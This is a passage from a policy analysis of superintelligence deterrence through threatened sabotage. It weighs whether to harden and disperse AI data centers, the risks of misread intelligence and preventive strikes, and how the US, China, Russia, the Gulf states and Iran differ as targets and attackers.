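Abecassis would move the red line back to something outsiders can watch, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Satellites can already see such data centers. A serious drawback is that this limit would also hold back AI that nobody fears. Because it would restrict most of today's AI industry, a government might resist it even more strongly than a ban on automated research.

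### The difficulty of seeing a rival's progress

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal suggests. The three RAND critics warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid intensity and may misread what it sees.

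Even good intelligence could often mislead. Suppose that one rival project in ten is about to automate its research, and that spies flag 80% of these dangerous projects but also 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 projects, they would flag eight dangerous ones and nine harmless ones. A government that struck every flagged project would hit a harmless one slightly more than half the time.

False alarms cause needless attacks and also weaken deterrence, because they make restraint less safe, which is Schelling's point about assurance. Suppose a government faces a 0.8 chance of a strike if it presses on and a 0.4 chance if it holds back, and that s, the chance that a strike succeeds, is 0.6. If it presses on, it gains 10 but loses 30 in a successful strike. Its expected loss from a strike is 0.8 × 0.6 × 30, or 14.4, which leaves it 4.4 worse off overall. If it holds back, it has no gain to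 lose, so a successful strike takes 20 instead of 30. Its expected loss is then 0.4 × 0.6 × 20, or 4.8, so it does slightly better by pressing on.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but say it comes from the race rather than from MAIM. They argue that governments will spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They describe security at most AI laboratories as lax, and they expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. Delaney agrees that China could probably follow American technical progress closely, but thinks predicting the consequences would be much harder.

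They are right that poor visibility is a problem either way. But a policy of attacking on uncertain evidence makes each misreading more dangerous, so this is only a partial defense of their position. They propose inspections, which states could demand under threat of attack. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state needs a way to see dangerous projects before it can credibly threaten them. The only way around this may be to threaten other things the rival values, but he thinks nobody has tried that, and it would be hard to tell apart from blackmail. Mueller points out that letting inspectors in may also make an attack easier, even as it calms a rival's suspicions.

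Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that Chinese threats and attacks would slow AI by at least six months. This is the product of three probabilities: about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60% chance of seriously disruptive attacks if so, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The estimate is a personal judgment, and it covers everything from hacking to nuclear weapons, so the chance that drones or conventional missiles would be decisive is lower.

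### The missile-defense analogy

The case against protecting data centers borrows from the reasoning behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. If one side had defended its cities, it would have been tempted to strike first, and the other side would have built more missiles to get through. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed to leave most of their own people undefended. The treaty let each country defend two sites, its capital and one field of missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Two years later they cut this to one site each.

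Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings about data centers. They think a government that no longer fears sabotage has less reason to slow down or admit inspectors. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival reveals its hostile intentions if it hardens its project while ignoring demands for talks and openness.

Mazarr thinks this gets the Cold War backward. He argues that peace lasted because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being able to carry one out. The superpowers put missiles in hardened silos and hid others in submarines. The 1972 treaty did not stop them, as it restricted the defense of cities much more than the protection of weapons.

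A data center is only partly like a city or a missile silo. It resembles a silo in that it is the target of a first strike, and a roof over it does not directly threaten anyone. But its owner does not need it to retaliate. If China destroyed every AI chip in Texas, American submarines could still respond. Protecting a training cluster therefore adds little to the owner's ability to retaliate, but it helps the owner finish the project that its rival fears.

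### The case for protection

The most practical reason to protect data centers is the threat of attack from other countries. Iran and Ukraine hit data centers in 2026 during wars that had nothing to do with superintelligence. The Council on Foreign Relations sees Ukraine's strikes as a sign of a fundamental risk to AI everywhere. If Iran has threatened an American company's site in the Gulf by name, the company can't leave the roof thin to reassure China.

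Mazarr would go further and protect the AI industry as a matter of national policy, by hiding and dispersing sites, defending them and adding spare capacity. He would pair this with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience, drawing on what stabilized the nuclear rivalry. They present it as a way to avoid disaster during the race and keep as many options as possible open for later, not as a way to win the race or slow it down.

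Safer data centers could reduce the pressure to strike first. A president who expects to lose the country's main AI project in a surprise attack has a reason to destroy the rival's drones or missiles beforehand, and the rival, knowing this, has a reason to use them early. If the project would survive an attack, the president can wait and check whether the alarm is real. Mueller also notes that most protective measures add little offensive power, so they should worry a rival less than new missiles would. He considers resilience one of the more attractive options for that reason, although he warns that no country can maximize both its own protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals.

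A limited compromise may be possible, because defenses against drones do little against the best missiles. Suppose nets, interceptors and stronger roofs cut an armed group's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1, but a major power's only from 0.9 to 0.85. The site would be much safer from the group but almost as exposed to the major power as before. The United States and Russia tried to make a similar distinction in 1997, when they signed agreements separating permitted defenses against shorter-range missiles from restricted ones, partly by the speed of the targets used in tests. The agreements never took effect, and the United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

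The line would be even less clear for data centers. Dispersing chips or building inside a mountain protects against both drones and missiles. An inspector could count interceptors, but could not easily tell whether a developer had spread its chips over ten states for safety or for cheaper electricity.

People also disagree about protection because they want different things from the race, and better evidence about drones will not settle that disagreement. For those who prefer a joint slowdown under threat of sabotage, Delaney recommends remote sites and cybersecurity short of the strictest level, so that rivals can see into AI projects and disrupt them without bombs. For those who prefer that the United States race ahead, Delaney recommends hardening data centers and investing in training across many sites.

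### Striking before the defenses are finished

Protection takes time to build, and a rival may decide to attack before it is finished. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, offers a framework for judging when a shift in power tempts states into preventive war. Building defenses is a small example of such a shift.

In the earlier example, the rival has a benefit B of 20. If it knows that it would lose 8 by striking, a strike on a dangerous project is worth 12 − 8, or 4, today, when s is 0.6. Once the defenses are ready and s is 0.3, the strike is worth 6 − 8, or −2. If nobody were building defenses, the rival would do best to wait until it knew whether the project was dangerous, and strike only if it was. With defenses on the way, it has to strike before they are ready or not at all, and an early strike is worthwhile if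 the rival is more than two-thirds sure that the project will become dangerous.

When a nuclear program was about to become harder to attack, Israel has sometimes struck first and sometimes held back. In June 1981 it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it could start up, partly because bombing a working reactor might have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. In 2012 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran's nuclear program would soon enter a "zone of immunity", as Iran moved work into the Fordow plant inside a mountain, but Israel didn't attack that year. The prospect of losing the chance to attack adds pressure, but leaders can still decide that an attack isn't worth the consequences. Mueller thinks the alternative to attacking has to look bearable, because desperate governments sometimes choose a disastrous war, as Japan did in 1941.

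So far there is no clear case of protection changing the credibility of a threat against a data center. Iran renewed its threats against AI sites in the Gulf a month after the UAE's plans for a better-protected campus became public, but it tied the threats to renewed fighting, not to the construction.

Owners can shorten the window for an attack by designing protection into a building, so that it is ready when the computers start. The rival could still attack the construction site, but it would destroy fewer chips and know less about their purpose. Adding sites gradually also avoids a single date after which an attack becomes much harder.

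### Heavier weapons

Fordow also shows that a determined attacker can respond to rock cover with heavier weapons. In June 2025 the United States dropped twelve of its largest bunker-busting bombs on the plant, each weighing about 13.6 metric tons, and President Trump announced the attack within hours. Small drones could not have done the job. The mountain left the plant vulnerable to only one country, and that country had no hope of hiding its role.

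The same could happen above ground. Suppose hardening cuts the success rate of drones from 60% to 10%, while missiles would still succeed 70% of the time. The attacker would lose 16 by using missiles, compared with 8 for drones, because the victim would know at once who fired the missiles and would hit back harder. A rival that values success at 20 (B = 20) would have used drones before the hardening, but afterward neither weapon is worth using. A rival that values success at 40, because it thinks its survival is at stake, would switch from drones to missiles, a more violent attack, and still expect to gain.

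Attackers in recent wars have switched weapons readily, as Russia did when it brought in jet-powered drones, but switching would be harder in peacetime. Mueller thinks no state could bomb American AI sites from the air anonymously, while smaller acts of sabotage might stay hidden.

An attacker could also switch from explosives to hacking or disloyal staff, neither of which a concrete roof would stop. This would kill fewer people, but it might not achieve much. Abecassis notes that developers watch their training runs closely enough that they might well notice tampering early, and that the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have. In the AI war games he has seen, covert sabotage slowed both sides down but never stopped them.

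### The United States, China and weaker states

Protection would matter most where a strike could do lasting damage and the attacker had little reason to fear retaliation, conditions that fit some countries much better than others.

| Country | As a target | As an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most of the world's compute at many sites; strong power to retaliate | Bases near China, but a high risk of war |
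| China | Less compute, and harder to replace; nuclear weapons | Few conventional ways to reach American sites; may prefer to copy |
| Russia | Little AI to lose; nuclear weapons | Strong motive if it falls far behind |
| Gulf states | A few large, exposed sites; limited power to retaliate | Little motive |
| Iran | No leading AI project | Can reach the Gulf, but not the American mainland, with its drones and missiles |

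The United States needs the least extra protection against China. Mueller observes that the size and variety of its AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively. A Chinese strike would probably cause a short delay at the risk of nuclear war, so w × s × D may be well below G even without nets or interceptors. Mueller worries, however, that private companies will refuse to give up efficiency for safety unless somebody convinces them of the danger. It would also be difficult to make America's AI industry vulnerable on purpose to reassure China, since the government would have to persuade many firms to leave themselves open to attack.

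An American threat against China is more credible than a Chinese threat against the United States, so hardening and dispersal would make more difference in China. MAIM therefore restrains China, which is behind, more than it restrains the United States, though the United States is most likely to reach superintelligence first.

China may not want to strike anyway. Mueller suggests that it might let the Americans make the breakthroughs, then steal or copy them and rely on its industry to put them to use faster. In that case, destroying American laboratories would cut off China's source of ideas. Mazarr writes that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat. For now, w seems to be low for reasons that have little to do with how well data centers are protected.

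Russia could be a more dangerous case than China. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it can't compete in any other way. Threatening Russia's data centers would hardly restrain it, since they matter so little to the race, and its nuclear weapons make other kinds of retaliation risky. Better protection of American sites would reduce Russia's chance of success, but it could encourage a wider war if it convinced Moscow that sabotage was hopeless.

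The Gulf states have no nuclear weapons and depend heavily on the United States to deter Iran, which attacked them in 2026 anyway. The UAE would gain nothing by leaving the Stargate campus exposed, since Iran has no AI project to hold back in return. Interceptors and concrete are more useful there than in Texas because they work best against cheap drones like Iran's.
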